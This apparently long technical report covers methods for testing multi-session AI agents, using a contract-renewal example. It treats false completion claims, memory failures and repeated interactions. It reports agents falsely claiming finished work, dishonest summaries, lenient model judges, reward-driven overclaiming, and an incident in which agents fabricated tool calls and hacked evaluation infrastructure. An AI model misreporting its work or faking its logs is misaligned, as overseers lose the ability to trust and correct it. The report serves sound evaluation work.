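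Developers' own tests can give much lower figures. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test built from old training transcripts in which a model had met clear failures, such as failing tests or missing features, and then misled the user in its summary. The researchers placed each transcript in the context of the model under test and asked it to summarize the work, sometimes neutrally and sometimes after praising the job. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8 but much better than all the other Claude models tested. A company blog, Digital Applied (2026), gives the new rate as 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

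That is far from Claude Fable 5's 73.6% on OverclaimBench, but the two tests measure different things. In Anthropic's test, the failures are plain in a fairly short transcript, and the model only has to mention them. On OverclaimBench, the agent has to keep track of what it has not done. Anthropic calls its diligence tests simple and short, and says they are less predictive of the long-context work where these failures are most likely. OverclaimBench is probably the better guide for a job like the contract renewals.

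The September 2026 card reports that Mythos 5.1 falsely claims completion less often than previous models in Anthropic's automated audit, but that the audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks.

### Why agents mark unfinished goals done

One cause of false completions is specific to work that spans several sessions. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its coding agents, in later sessions, saw existing progress and declared the whole project finished. The agents also tended to attempt too much at once and run out of context partway, so the next session began with half-built, undocumented code and little indication of what was missing. An agent handling contracts could make the same mistake if it began its third session with a register full of signed renewals. The mistake would appear in the log as a claim of completion early in a new session, before the agent had looked at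 the individual goals. Anthropic observed this during engineering work and did not report how often it happened.

Another possible cause is what Anthropic calls "context anxiety", a model's tendency to wrap up work near what it takes to be its context limit. The tendency was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, but Anthropic gives no rate for it. If it leads an agent to mark its remaining goals done, false marks should cluster late in the context window, and the same goals should be falsely marked less often in a fresh window. Context anxiety is unlikely to explain much of the OverclaimBench result, because each set of files fitted within every model's context window, though a model that underestimated its limit might still have stopped early.

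According to the March post, agents asked to evaluate their own work also tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can settle the matter, but agents also showed poor judgment on tasks with verifiable results. Reasoning before answering does not necessarily help. Advani read the reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, the model with the most false claims, and found that it reasoned that the action should have worked, then reported that it had, without checking the state of the environment. In the contract job, an agent making this mistake would see that supplier 7's contract is awaiting signature, reason that the supplier has agreed to everything, and mark the renewal done.

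Finally, the agent may run a real check that is too weak for the goal. The November post describes agents marking software features complete without testing them end to end. In an example from the March post, a single agent built a game maker in which the characters appeared on screen but did not respond to input. A test of whether the characters appeared would have passed, while an end-to-end test would have caught the fault. Similarly, a contract agent might confirm that the register holds a signed contract for supplier 4 but never compare the price. Its report of the check would be accurate, but the goal would still be unfinished. To identify this cause, the tester compares the agent's check with the conditions written before the run.

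Training may cause several of these failures. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if a model is scored in training only on its report, a convincing claim of completion may earn as much reward as the work itself, and admitting that something is missing may even be penalized. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported, and so never learned the difference between reporting work and doing it. They did not test either explanation. They note that OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Without comparable figures for the models before that training, we can't tell how much it helped.

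### Program, model or human judge

A program is the best way to check completion when the conditions are facts in a database. It gives the same answer every time, however confident the agent's report is. However, it tests only what its author thought to include, so it can fail in the same way as an agent's own check. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of the claimed solutions on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, reflected weak tests or leaked training data rather than genuine fixes.

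A separate model can judge conditions that are hard to check with code, such as whether an email answers a supplier's question, but it may be lenient too. The evaluator in the March 2026 experiments used a browser to operate the finished application as a user would. In early runs it tested superficially, and when it identified real faults, it concluded that they were not serious and approved the work. The engineer read its logs, found judgments he or she disagreed with, and revised its instructions. After several rounds of this, the grading seemed reasonable, but the evaluator still missed some bugs in deeply nested features.

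Part of the remedy is not to let the model decide the overall result. In Anthropic's design, each criterion had a threshold, and a stage failed if it fell below any of them. For the contract job, the model could answer yes or no to each condition, and a program could approve the renewal only if every condition was met. This would prevent the model from reporting that the price is wrong and approving the renewal anyway.

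A model is less able to judge completion from the transcript alone than by inspecting the environment, as the judge in FlashAdventure did. Advani gave 295 tau2-bench transcripts to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No judge exceeded 0.65 under any instructions, and giving the judges the full task specification helped little. They rated failed runs in which the agent ended with confident language as more complete than failed runs in which it admitted failure.

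Advani reports similarly poor results on AppWorld, with a best score of 0.54, but these are weaker evidence because the comparison contained only failed runs. In some the agent claimed success, and in others it admitted failure. A perfect judge would answer that none of the runs was complete, so it would also score 0.5. The judges in both tests are older than the current leading models, so the exact figures may not hold today.

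The choice of judge model also affects the score. When Zheng and colleagues had two versions of Gemini grade the same run, the newer one scored it 3.12 percentage points lower. Testers comparing two agents, or one agent before and after a change, need to use the same judge throughout.

OverclaimBench sensibly divides the check between a program and a model. The program uses the log to determine which files reached the agent's context. The model, Claude Opus 4.8, receives that list and the agent's report, so it doesn't have to work out what the agent did. It only classifies the report as claiming a full review, admitting a gap or doing neither.

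Human judges are slow and expensive, but some conditions depend on their opinion, and they are needed to check the other judges. A person playing the game discovered that the characters did not respond. Reading the agent's final report is much less useful than trying out its work. Smyth and colleagues cite research showing that people think assertive answers are more factual than they are, and that training on human feedback can make a model more convincing without making it more correct.

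A company with thousands of runs may be unable to check them all. Advani trained simple classifiers for this case, using word patterns in past tau2-bench runs. The 10% of runs that the classifier rated most suspicious included 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best model judge. Half of the flagged runs were false alarms, and classifiers trained on airline tasks were much less accurate on retail tasks, and vice versa. Such a classifier can help a company decide which contracts to look up first, but it can't replace the lookup.

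### Honest mistake or knowingly false report

A tester can count goals falsely marked complete without deciding whether the agent knew they were incomplete. Smyth and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition of overclaiming. But whether the agent knew matters when choosing a remedy. An agent that overlooked something may need a better check, while better checks alone may not be enough for an agent that misreports what it knows.

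A reviewer first needs to establish what the agent had seen when it marked the goal complete. Suppose supplier 7 writes that it will sign in the afternoon, and the agent marks the renewal done that evening without searching the register. This looks like a careless mistake, because the agent had seen no evidence that the renewal was unsigned. If it had searched the register and seen "awaiting signature", its own context would contradict the mark. That is more troubling, but it doesn't prove that the agent knowingly made a false report, since an agent can fail to use information in its context. The clearest evidence would be reasoning in which the agent notes that supplier 7 has not signed and decides to report the renewal as done anyway.

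In the June 2026 card, Anthropic says there is "no bright line" between ignoring a mistake and missing it. It adds that ignoring becomes the more likely explanation as models get better at spotting errors, so it treats a lack of diligence as a possible alignment failure.

An agent's written reasoning can show that it knew a goal was unfinished when it marked the goal complete, but an agent may also know this without writing it down. According to the Anthropic card of September 2026, unfaithful reasoning is slightly more common in Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Opus 5. Researchers who can examine a model's internal activity have another source of evidence, and Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.1 found signs of what it calls "knowing fabrication", as in earlier models. Someone testing a commercial agent from outside usually can't examine its internal activity.

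The tester can also ask the agent directly. Anthropic did this in a test where models solved problems on its internal systems and could come across leaked answers. When asked in a follow-up message, models that had seen leaks admitted it in the vast majority of cases. They were less open about it in their original reports, especially if the instructions had said that using leaks was cheating. In the contract job, the tester could ask, "Did you confirm that supplier 7 signed?" If the agent admits that it did not, the information was available to it. But it may have reread its history only because of the question, so the tester cannot tell from the admission what guided the original report.

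In *Done, But Not Sure*, some agents reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation, or they may have used the report as a standard way to exit, whatever the state of the task. The test could not distinguish these explanations because it recorded only what the agents did.

The record itself may also be false. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of fabricated tool calls. If a contract agent could write to its own log, an entry showing a successful search of the register would not prove that the search took place, so the tester would need the register's own access records.

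## Finding the stage at which a recorded fact is lost

An end-state check can show that supplier 4's contract has the wrong price, but not why the agent wrote €46 after the supplier had quoted €42. The agent may have failed to note the new price, deleted the note later, drafted the contract without opening its notes, or written €46 even though €42 was in its context. These faults need different fixes, so the tester has to trace the price from the supplier's email to the contract.

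### Four stages and the evidence for each

A fact that a later session needs passes through four stages. Each leaves its own evidence in the log:

| Stage | The fact passes if | Evidence of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Written | The agent puts it in the external notes | The supplier's email is in the log, but no later edit to the notes contains the new price |
| Kept | The notes still hold the current value when the agent needs it | An edit deleted the value or replaced it with a wrong one |
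| Brought back | The value is in the prompt from which the model chose its action | The notes hold €42, but that prompt does not |
| Used | The action reflects the value | The prompt contains €42, and the contract says €46 |

If the agent noted supplier 4's price as €46 in the first session and noted nothing in the second, the new price of €42 was lost at the writing stage, even though the notes contain a price for that supplier. If the notes contain both prices but don't show which is newer, €42 counts as kept. The tester should still record that the old price was there, because it can cause a loss later.

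These tests require a copy of the notes after every edit and the full prompt for every action. A log entry showing that the agent opened its notes on Thursday morning is not enough, because compaction may have removed the text from the prompt before the agent drafted the contract that afternoon.

These losses are rarely visible in the agent's output. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls them silent because the extracted facts look well formed and the final answers are fluent. In the paper's example, a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, overwrote a stored fact about a car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while the 8B version left the fact unchanged. A reader would notice the mistake only by comparing the notes before and after the edit.

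In a test reported in *MemDoctor* (2026), a model was given the whole log and asked which stage had caused each of 215 wrong answers from a memory system. Its first diagnosis was the answering stage in 74% of cases. Repairs based on its diagnoses recovered 32% of the failures that were not yes/no questions, hardly more than the 31% recovered by having the system answer again with step-by-step analysis. A version that checked one stage at a time recovered 60%.

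Another case from the same work shows why the check has to start from the original source. The researchers removed a figure from a stored record, leaving only the statement that a change cut lead time "by a significant amount". The system gave that as its answer, and the model reviewing the answer found nothing wrong because it matched the record. Only a check for details missing from the record led back to the original conversation, which contained the figure.

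### Eight facts from the contract job

Suppose that in the first two sessions of another run of the contract job, the agent learns eight facts that it needs for contracts in the third. It reads supplier 11's new delivery address but makes no note of it. It notes who will sign for supplier 10, then deletes that line when it shortens its notes. Supplier 1's early-payment discount is in the notes, but the agent opens only the part that lists prices. Two more facts are in the prompt when the agent drafts the contracts, but it acts on neither. It uses the other three correctly.

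| Fact | Written | Kept | Brought back | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier 11's delivery address | No | | | |
| Supplier 10's signatory | Yes | No | | |
| Supplier 1's discount | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Supplier 4's price of €42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supplier 8's quarterly delivery | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prices of suppliers 2, 3 and 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Facts remaining, of 8** | **7** | **6** | **5** | **3** |

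The rate for each stage is the number of facts that passed it divided by the number that reached it. Multiplying the four rates gives the share of needed facts that the agent used:

7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 3/5 = 3/8, or 37.5%

The ignore rate is the share of facts in the agent's context that it did not use. Five facts reached the context and the agent used three, so the ignore rate is 1 − 3/5 = 2/5, or 40%. The three facts that never reached the context don't count, because the agent could not have ignored them.

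Four of the seven facts that the agent wrote down are forgotten recorded facts.

The stage rates also suggest where a repair would help most. If the agent used everything in its context, it would use five facts instead of three. If retrieval were perfect and the agent still used three-fifths of what it retrieved, it would use 3.6 facts on average. The second estimate assumes that the agent would use the same share of its notes after retrieving more of them. That may be wrong, since Huang and colleagues found that retrieving more items sometimes made agents less successful. The sample is also far too small to choose a repair, because with two facts ignored out of five, a standard 95% interval for the ignore rate runs from about 12% to 77%.

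The tester should count each fact once for every action that needs it, so a price that must be stated in both the contract and the covering letter counts as two cases. The tester should exclude cases in which the agent was right to disregard a note. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that good use of a memory can mean rejecting it when more reliable evidence contradicts it. For example, if supplier 4 lowers its price again on Thursday morning, the agent should ignore the €42 in its notes.

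### Behavioral state decay

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu et al.) uses the term "behavioral state decay" for cases where information stops influencing an agent's decisions, even if it is still available. The information can be a task requirement, a fact about the environment, an earlier attempt, an error diagnosis or an unfinished subgoal.

In one airline customer-service task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the agent's search showed a regular membership. The agent paid compensation because of the claim. In another case, a command-line agent kept retrying file edits that had already failed.

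The term covers more than the ignore rate does, because it includes information that has dropped out of the context window. In the four-stage analysis, that would be a loss at the bringing-back stage. The word "decay" also implies that the information once guided the agent, which the airline example does not show. A tester could show this by finding an action that reflected the fact before the agent failed to use it. For example, the agent might confirm €42 in an email to supplier 4 on Tuesday but write €46 in the contract on Thursday, with the confirmed price in its context both times.

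Wu and colleagues found that reminders from a second agent raised success rates, which suggests that the problem is real but does not show how often it occurs. To measure its frequency, a tester needs tasks with a known correct value and logs that show whether the agent had that value.

### How MERIT tests memory through actions

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) presents MERIT, a benchmark that measures whether remembered facts change how an agent uses its tools. Each episode is one session in which the agent talks to a simulated user and can change a small database. Four to six episodes about the same people or systems form a sequence.

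A sequence might concern a partial refund. In the *plant* episode, a customer and the agent agree on an amount, and the customer tells the agent not to pay it yet. In an optional *update* episode, they change the amount. In the *probe* episode, the customer asks for the refund without stating the amount, so the agent can succeed only if it remembers the agreed amount. Agents without memory succeeded on 83% to 100% of the episodes that don't depend on earlier ones, so the tools and tasks themselves were manageable.

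The tasks come from customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. Easy probes need one fact, medium probes need several, and hard probes need the latest value of a fact that changed.

The benchmark has two safeguards against agents succeeding without memory. When a task is generated, a program confirms that the required value does not appear in the probe's inputs or the initial database. Each value is also unique within its sequence, so the agent can't pick it up from a different task.

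MERIT's other safeguard counts a probe as a success only if the goal is unmet when the probe begins and met when it ends. Before this rule, some agents in early trials paid the refund during the plant episode despite the instruction to wait, and the later probe counted as a success even though the agent did nothing in it. In the pilot study, 22 probes began with the goal already met, and all of them count as failures.

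Mishra and Mishra compared agents without memory to agents with five designs:

- *Full replay* puts the transcripts of all earlier episodes in the prompt.
- *Retrieval* stores earlier text and fetches the passages closest in meaning to the current request. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
- *Summary* has a model rewrite a running summary after every episode.
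- *Fact store* has a model extract individual facts and overwrite the old value when a new one arrives.
- *Hybrid* combines the fact store with retrieval.

These are the researchers' own versions of common designs, not commercial products. Within each comparison, only the block of memory in the prompt changed, while the model, tools and other instructions stayed the same.

To calculate the ignore rate, a program selects the probes in which every required value was in that block, then searches the agent's tool calls for those values. If any value is missing, the program counts the memory as ignored.

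### What MERIT found

The pilot used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and covered 9,940 episodes. Each combination of domain, difficulty and memory design had ten sequences of five episodes. Without memory, the agent succeeded on none of the probes.

A larger study added 13,500 episodes. It ran GPT-4.1 mini three times and two other models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, once each. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the summaries and extracted the facts for all of them. The table shows success rates on updated facts, from the lowest to the highest of the three domains:

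| Memory design | GPT-4.1 mini, pilot | GPT-4.1 mini, three runs | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | 0.95–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retrieval | 0.35–0.70 | 0.37–0.70 | 0.45–0.70 | 0.30–0.95 |
| Summary | 0.70–1.00 | 0.80–1.00 | 0.90–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fact store | 0.75–1.00 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.70–1.00 |

In the larger study, agents without memory succeeded on at most 5% of these probes.

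Retrieval was also unpredictable. On updated facts in customer support, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.45, 0.90 and 0.75 in its three runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 did well in two domains but scored only 0.30 in personal assistance. A company that tested retrieval once, with one model, could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

The pilot's ignore rate comes from the same combination of retrieval and updated facts. The latest value was in the retrieved block in 55 probes, and the agent acted on it in 30, so the ignore rate is 25/55, or 45%. The rate was 53% with an earlier, keyword-only version of retrieval, so better retrieval made little difference.

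We can use these figures to estimate roughly how many failures occurred at each of the last two stages. The pilot's scores are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests 20 probes per domain and 60 in all. If so, retrieval returned the latest value in 55 of 60 cases (92%), and the agent used it in 30. That would mean 25 of the 30 failures happened after the agent had received the right value.

The 25 may not all have been the same mistake. According to Mishra and Mishra, the agents saw the old and new values together and picked the old one, averaged the two, or asked which was right. A purchasing department might be happy for an agent to ask about a price, but asking counts as a failure in the ignore rate.

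The program that traces values also overstates the ignore rate. A person checked 100 episodes without seeing the program's results and reached the same result in 93. In the other seven, the program marked the value as unused, but the person judged that the agent had used it, typically in a different format. If the same share of the 55 cases were wrong, about four of the 25 values marked as ignored would have been used, and the ignore rate would be about 38%. This correction is approximate because the 100 episodes were not a simple random sample and only one person checked them.

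The hybrid did worse than the fact store alone on updated facts in all three domains of the pilot, scoring 0.50 to 0.80 compared with 0.75 to 1.00. The fact store had removed the old values, but retrieval put them back in the prompt.

Agents using full replay had trouble when a task needed several facts. In customer support, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded on only 60% of these medium probes, although every fact was in its prompt. The agents tended to act on the facts closest to the wording of the task and leave out the rest. This matters for the contract job, which needs a price, dates, an address and a signatory at once.

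The fact store had a problem at the writing stage. It succeeded on every medium probe in IT operations when it used extraction rules that the researchers had adjusted by hand for each domain. When a general model extracted the facts instead, the score fell to 0.40 because the model missed facts that the rules had caught. Someone who looked only at the failed actions could easily think the agent had ignored its memory.

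Mishra and Mishra also ran two newer models on updated facts in customer support. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on every probe with full replay, the summary or the fact store, but on only 75% with retrieval, barely better than GPT-4.1 mini's average of 70% in the same domain. However, if every success depended on the retrieved value, Sonnet 5's ignore rate with retrieval was at most 25%.

Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on only 75% of the probes even with full replay. It quoted the correct refund amount but declined to pay it without a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. A cautious company might want this behavior, so the tester should read some of the cases where the agent seems to have ignored a fact before concluding that it lost track.

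This is a preprint by two independent researchers, who published their hypotheses before the experiments and released the code and traces. Its main weakness is its small scale. There are only ten sequences per combination, and each has at most six episodes with scripted users, whereas the contract agent may read hundreds of emails. The short sequences probably favor the summary especially, since it has little to compress. The 45% figure comes from one small model, and the study includes only one full implementation of each memory design.

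### Why retrieval fails on updated facts

When a supplier changes the price of a product, a memory store that keeps everything holds both the old price and the new one. A search for the price matches both about equally well, because similarity in meaning does not show which is newer.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search ranks an outdated statement above the current one, using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. The store held each version of a fact as a separate sentence, and the questions asked for the current value without naming it. On the 468 facts reserved for testing, embedding search ranked an outdated statement first for 53% of the questions and a current one first for 46%. Keyword search ranked an outdated statement first for 59%.

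Sorting the two closest matches by date put a current statement first for 92.5% of the questions. But sorting doesn't remove outdated statements, and for 97% of the questions, the five statements passed to the model included both a current and an outdated version. Murshed compared two systems that had the same top result as each other on every question, but only one of them kept the outdated statements. Without dates in the prompt, the two models that read the results were 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points less accurate when the results included outdated statements. A tester who checks only whether the top result is correct would miss this difference.

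In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of the old value. They took 74 questions from MemoryAgentBench about facts that had changed. In one condition, the model saw the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, it saw the outdated statement in place of one of the unrelated ones. They told the model that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced earlier ones.

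Both models answered every question correctly when no outdated statement was present. When one was present, Qwen2.5-7B answered 33 of 74 questions correctly (44.6%) and Qwen3-14B answered 65 (87.8%). The models gave the old value in all 50 errors. Retrieval can't explain these errors, because the newest statement was always in the prompt.

The test favored the old values, though, because the benchmark's updates are invented and the outdated statement often agrees with what the model learned in training. For example, when one question asks who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, the outdated answer is Pierre Beaumarchais, who did write it, and the "new" answer is Thomas Kyd. The effect may be weaker for prices, since a model wouldn't have learned in training that supplier 4 charges €46. Both models are also small, and the larger one did much better.

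In MERIT, the summary and the fact store avoided this conflict by removing the old value before the model had to choose. Full replay left both values in the prompt but still succeeded on nearly every updated fact. One likely reason is that the model could read the conversation in which the customer changed the amount. Retrieved fragments may leave out that part of the conversation.

A loss at the last stage can come from how the notes keep old values. If the agent had the current price, €42, in its prompt but wrote €46, the tester should search the same prompt for €46. If it is there without a date, the agent had to guess which price was current. If it isn't there, the agent must have got the figure from somewhere else, such as an old draft it copied.

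### When overwriting fails

A store that overwrites old values helps only if it notices the new value and replaces the right entry. Both steps can fail.

StaleBench shows that a memory store's accuracy depends heavily on recognizing when two statements concern the same fact. When every statement used the subject's full name, a store that matched names exactly put the current value first for 97.2% of the questions. When Murshed used short forms for later mentions, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the score fell to 16.9%. A store that matched statements by similarity fell from 85.9% to 51.3%. Keeping every statement and sorting the closest matches by date scored 73.7% in this harder test. An overwriting store with a list of alternative names reached 77.6%, and Murshed got higher scores by also working out which full name each question referred to. In the contract job, the register might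 list supplier 4 under its full legal name while its emails use an abbreviation. An exact-match store would then create another entry and leave the old price in place.

Some updates are only implied. If supplier 4 says it has moved its warehouse, the agent has to infer that the collection address in its notes is out of date. *STALE* (2026) tests this with 400 scenarios. Models sometimes recognized that a memory was outdated but still failed to act on the updated one. They were also easily misled by requests that assumed the old information was still true, and they struggled when one change made several other facts obsolete. Resolving conflicts between old and new information when writing to memory improved performance substantially.

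The new value may also never reach the store. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial and open-source memory systems on conversations between an assistant and 20 simulated users, whose histories average about 160,000 tokens each. Unlike most question-answering benchmarks, it scores a system separately on extracting facts, updating them and answering questions after each session.

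| System | Facts extracted | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Zep | Not available | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |

All the systems except MemOS missed more than half of the updates. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extraction stage, because a system that never stored the original fact could not update it later. Systems seldom made a wrong update, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because so few facts were updated at all.

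Irrelevant material can make extraction much worse. When unrelated dialogue lengthened each history to a million tokens, Mem0 extracted only 3.2% of the facts and missed 98.5% of the updates. MemOS extracted 81.9% of the facts, more than it had from the shorter histories, but it also stored more false information. In the longer histories, it kept out of memory only 29% of the untrue things that the assistant had mentioned and the user had not confirmed.

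In these results, a fact that was stored but hard to find could count as missed, because the researchers checked each update by searching the system for the ten most relevant memories. Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS, the system that did best.

The results seem to conflict with MERIT, where the fact store handled updates well. The likely explanation is that MERIT's users state a few important facts in short conversations, while a HaluMem system has to pick out hundreds of facts per user from long ones. A fact store may therefore work well for 12 supplier prices but poorly for everything the suppliers mention in their emails. The tester should measure the writing stage on the agent's actual correspondence before relying on a fact store to keep prices current.

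### Whether other studies find the same loss at the last stage

The closest independent evidence concerns conversation, not tool use. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 user preferences in *Know It, Act on It*. For each preference, they asked a direct question, such as whether the user has seasonal allergies, and separately gave a task in which the answer should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. A model judged whether the plan took the preference into account better than a plan made without memory.

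Four of the systems had the whole history in their prompt, about 30,000 tokens on average, so retrieval could not fail. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, still acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall when asked. GPT-4o mini acted on 16.3%, but on 54.6% when it used Mem0 instead of the full history. This suggests that short statements of fact are easier to act on than a long transcript.

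How a user mentioned a preference affected the earlier stages. Mem0 correctly answered 97.7% of the questions about a preference when the user had stated it directly, but only 30.9% when it had come up in passing, for example in an email that the user wanted polished. We can't tell from these questions whether Mem0 failed to write the preference down or failed to find it. A delivery address that supplier 11 mentions at the end of an email about something else is more likely to be lost than one in an email headed "New address".

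*We Are What We Remember* (2026) reports a similar gap in role-played dialogue. The best memory system scored 20.1 percentage points higher when asked directly about a fact than when its character had to show knowledge of that fact in conversation.

Other studies report the share of all errors that happened after retrieval, which is different from the ignore rate. The two happen to be equal in the example with eight facts, where two of the five losses were at the last stage and both measures are 2/5. In MERIT's pilot, the share would be 25 of 30 failures, or 83%, while the ignore rate was 45%.

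*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that in three memory systems, 61% to 62% of errors happened after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. The split between retrieval failures and later errors varied widely by system. On tasks where a memory conflicted with other evidence, 74.1% of A-Mem's errors came after retrieval, while 95.7% of LightMem's came from failing to retrieve the memory.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found more losses at retrieval. In five of six agents, 51.6% to 64.1% of errors occurred in runs that never found any of the key documents. These agents were searching for new information, not consulting their own notes, and may have had more trouble knowing what to look for. The study also counted an error as a failure of use if the agent had found only some of the key documents. Under MERIT's stricter rule, which required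 every needed value to be present, even fewer errors would count as failures of use.

*Keep It InMind* (2026) describes facts that a system demonstrably stored but did not retrieve, because the request did not resemble them. A note that supplier 8 closes its factory in August has little in common with a request to draft a delivery schedule. More thorough searching doesn't necessarily help, because the agent would have to suspect a closure before it could search for one.

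Together, these studies support MERIT's finding that agents often fail to act on facts in their context. The ignore rate and the stage at which most facts are lost depend on the model, the task and the way the system stores facts, so the studies do not support 45% as a general ignore rate or the idea that most facts are lost at the last stage.

### Replaying the action to confirm the stage

The log shows the last stage a fact reached, but it doesn't prove that repairing the next stage would have led to the right action. The tester can check this by rerunning the action with part of the memory system replaced by a correct version.

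*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) compares three conditions. In the first, the agent uses its own notes and its own retrieval. In the second, the researchers supply the right entries from the agent's own notes. In the third, they supply the correct facts, regardless of what the notes contain. An improvement from the first condition to the second points to a problem with retrieval. A further improvement in the third points to a problem with what the agent wrote or failed to keep. Errors that remain in the third occur because the agent fails to use the facts it was given.

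For supplier 4, the tester would restore the job to its state just before the agent drafted the contract, disconnect the email and signature tools, and run three copies. The first would proceed as before. The second would receive the agent's own lines about supplier 4, and the third would receive a plain statement that the current price is €42.

Feng and colleagues used a related method on 722 cases in which the agent, using Mem0, could recall a preference but did not act on it. First giving the agent the original conversation containing the preference corrected 30.7% of the cases, which they classified as retrieval failures. Stating the preference outright corrected another 53.0%, which they attributed to the agent's failure to extract it from the conversation. The remaining 16.2% failed even then. For preferences that the user had stated directly, retrieval failure was the most common cause,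 at 48.7%.

An agent that can answer a question about a fact but fails to act on it may not have ignored the fact. The fact may have been missing from its context when it acted, or present only as part of a longer text whose relevance the agent missed. The ignore rate should count a fact only if it was in the prompt that led to the action, and the tester should note whether the prompt stated it plainly.

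The unchanged copy is needed for comparison because model output varies from one attempt to the next. In *MemDoctor*, nearly a third of the failures disappeared when the system tried again with more careful reasoning. If the agent writes €42 as often in the unchanged copy as in the copy with the price supplied, the replay has not shown at which stage the price was lost.

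## Detecting interactions repeated after they were finished

A needless repeat may leave no trace in the contract register, so the tester has to go through the interaction log in order, listing each finished interaction and flagging any later one that matches it. The tester then looks for a reason that would justify the repeat.

### Keeping the ledger

Each ledger entry records only whom or what the agent addressed, the purpose of the interaction, and its result. The first email to supplier 9, for example, becomes "supplier 9, acceptance of terms, accepted". The tester should take the result from the supplier's reply or the register, because the agent may have left it out of its notes.

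An entry is finished once the agent has a definite answer, even if the answer is no. Supplier 6 hasn't replied, so its entry is still open, and sending it a reminder doesn't match a finished entry.

The purpose is the hardest part to define. If the tester labels everything "renewal", asking supplier 4 for a price and asking it to sign would count as having the same purpose. If the labels follow the wording too closely, "Do you accept the terms?" and "Can you confirm that the terms are fine?" would count as having different purposes. A workable rule is that two messages have the same purpose if the answer to the first would also answer the second. A program can fill in the ledger for tool calls with fixed fields, such as signature requests, but a person or a model has to read the emails.

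The tester clears a flag in any of three cases:

- *The relevant state has changed.* Supplier 2 quoted a price and then announced a new price list, so the agent asks for the price again.
- *The first attempt failed and another might succeed.* Supplier 8 sent a delivery schedule, but the file would not open.
- *A second check was part of the job.* The department wants every delivery address confirmed on the day the contract goes out.

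An example of the first case comes from *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, an August 2026 post by the blogger Derek James. His game has a crank that turns a room elsewhere in a dungeon. Claude Opus 5 turned the crank, returned to a room it had already visited, and found that a closed passage had opened. A program that flagged every return to a visited room would have flagged this move, even though it solved the puzzle.

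### A worked count

Suppose that in another run of the contract job the agent sends 40 messages to the 12 suppliers. Six of them match a finished entry in the ledger:

| Message | Earlier result | Reason to repeat it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks supplier 9 whether it accepts the terms | Accepted | None | Needless |
| Asks supplier 5 who will sign | Named its sales director | None | Needless |
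| Asks supplier 3 how long delivery takes | Three weeks | None | Needless |
| Sends supplier 12 its contract for signature | Signed | None | Needless |
| Asks supplier 2 for its unit price | Quoted a price | New price list announced | Justified |
| Asks supplier 1 to confirm its delivery address | Confirmed | Department requires a check on the day | Justified |

Two of the six were justified, which leaves four needless repeats, or 10% of the 40 messages.

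That percentage depends on how many other messages the agent wrote. With 40 more necessary messages, the same four repeats would be 5%. Dividing the number of needlessly reopened exchanges by the number of finished exchanges avoids this problem, since only finished exchanges can be repeated needlessly. If the agent finished 25 exchanges and needlessly reopened four, the result is 16%. Both percentages are imprecise with only four repeats.

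Simpler ways of matching do much worse on the same log. Suppose only two of the 40 messages copy an earlier one word for word: the second signature request to supplier 12, which comes from a template, and the reminder to supplier 6. Exact string matching would flag both, but only the signature request is a needless repeat. The reminder is a legitimate follow-up. Exact matching would also miss the three needless repeats that the agent had reworded.

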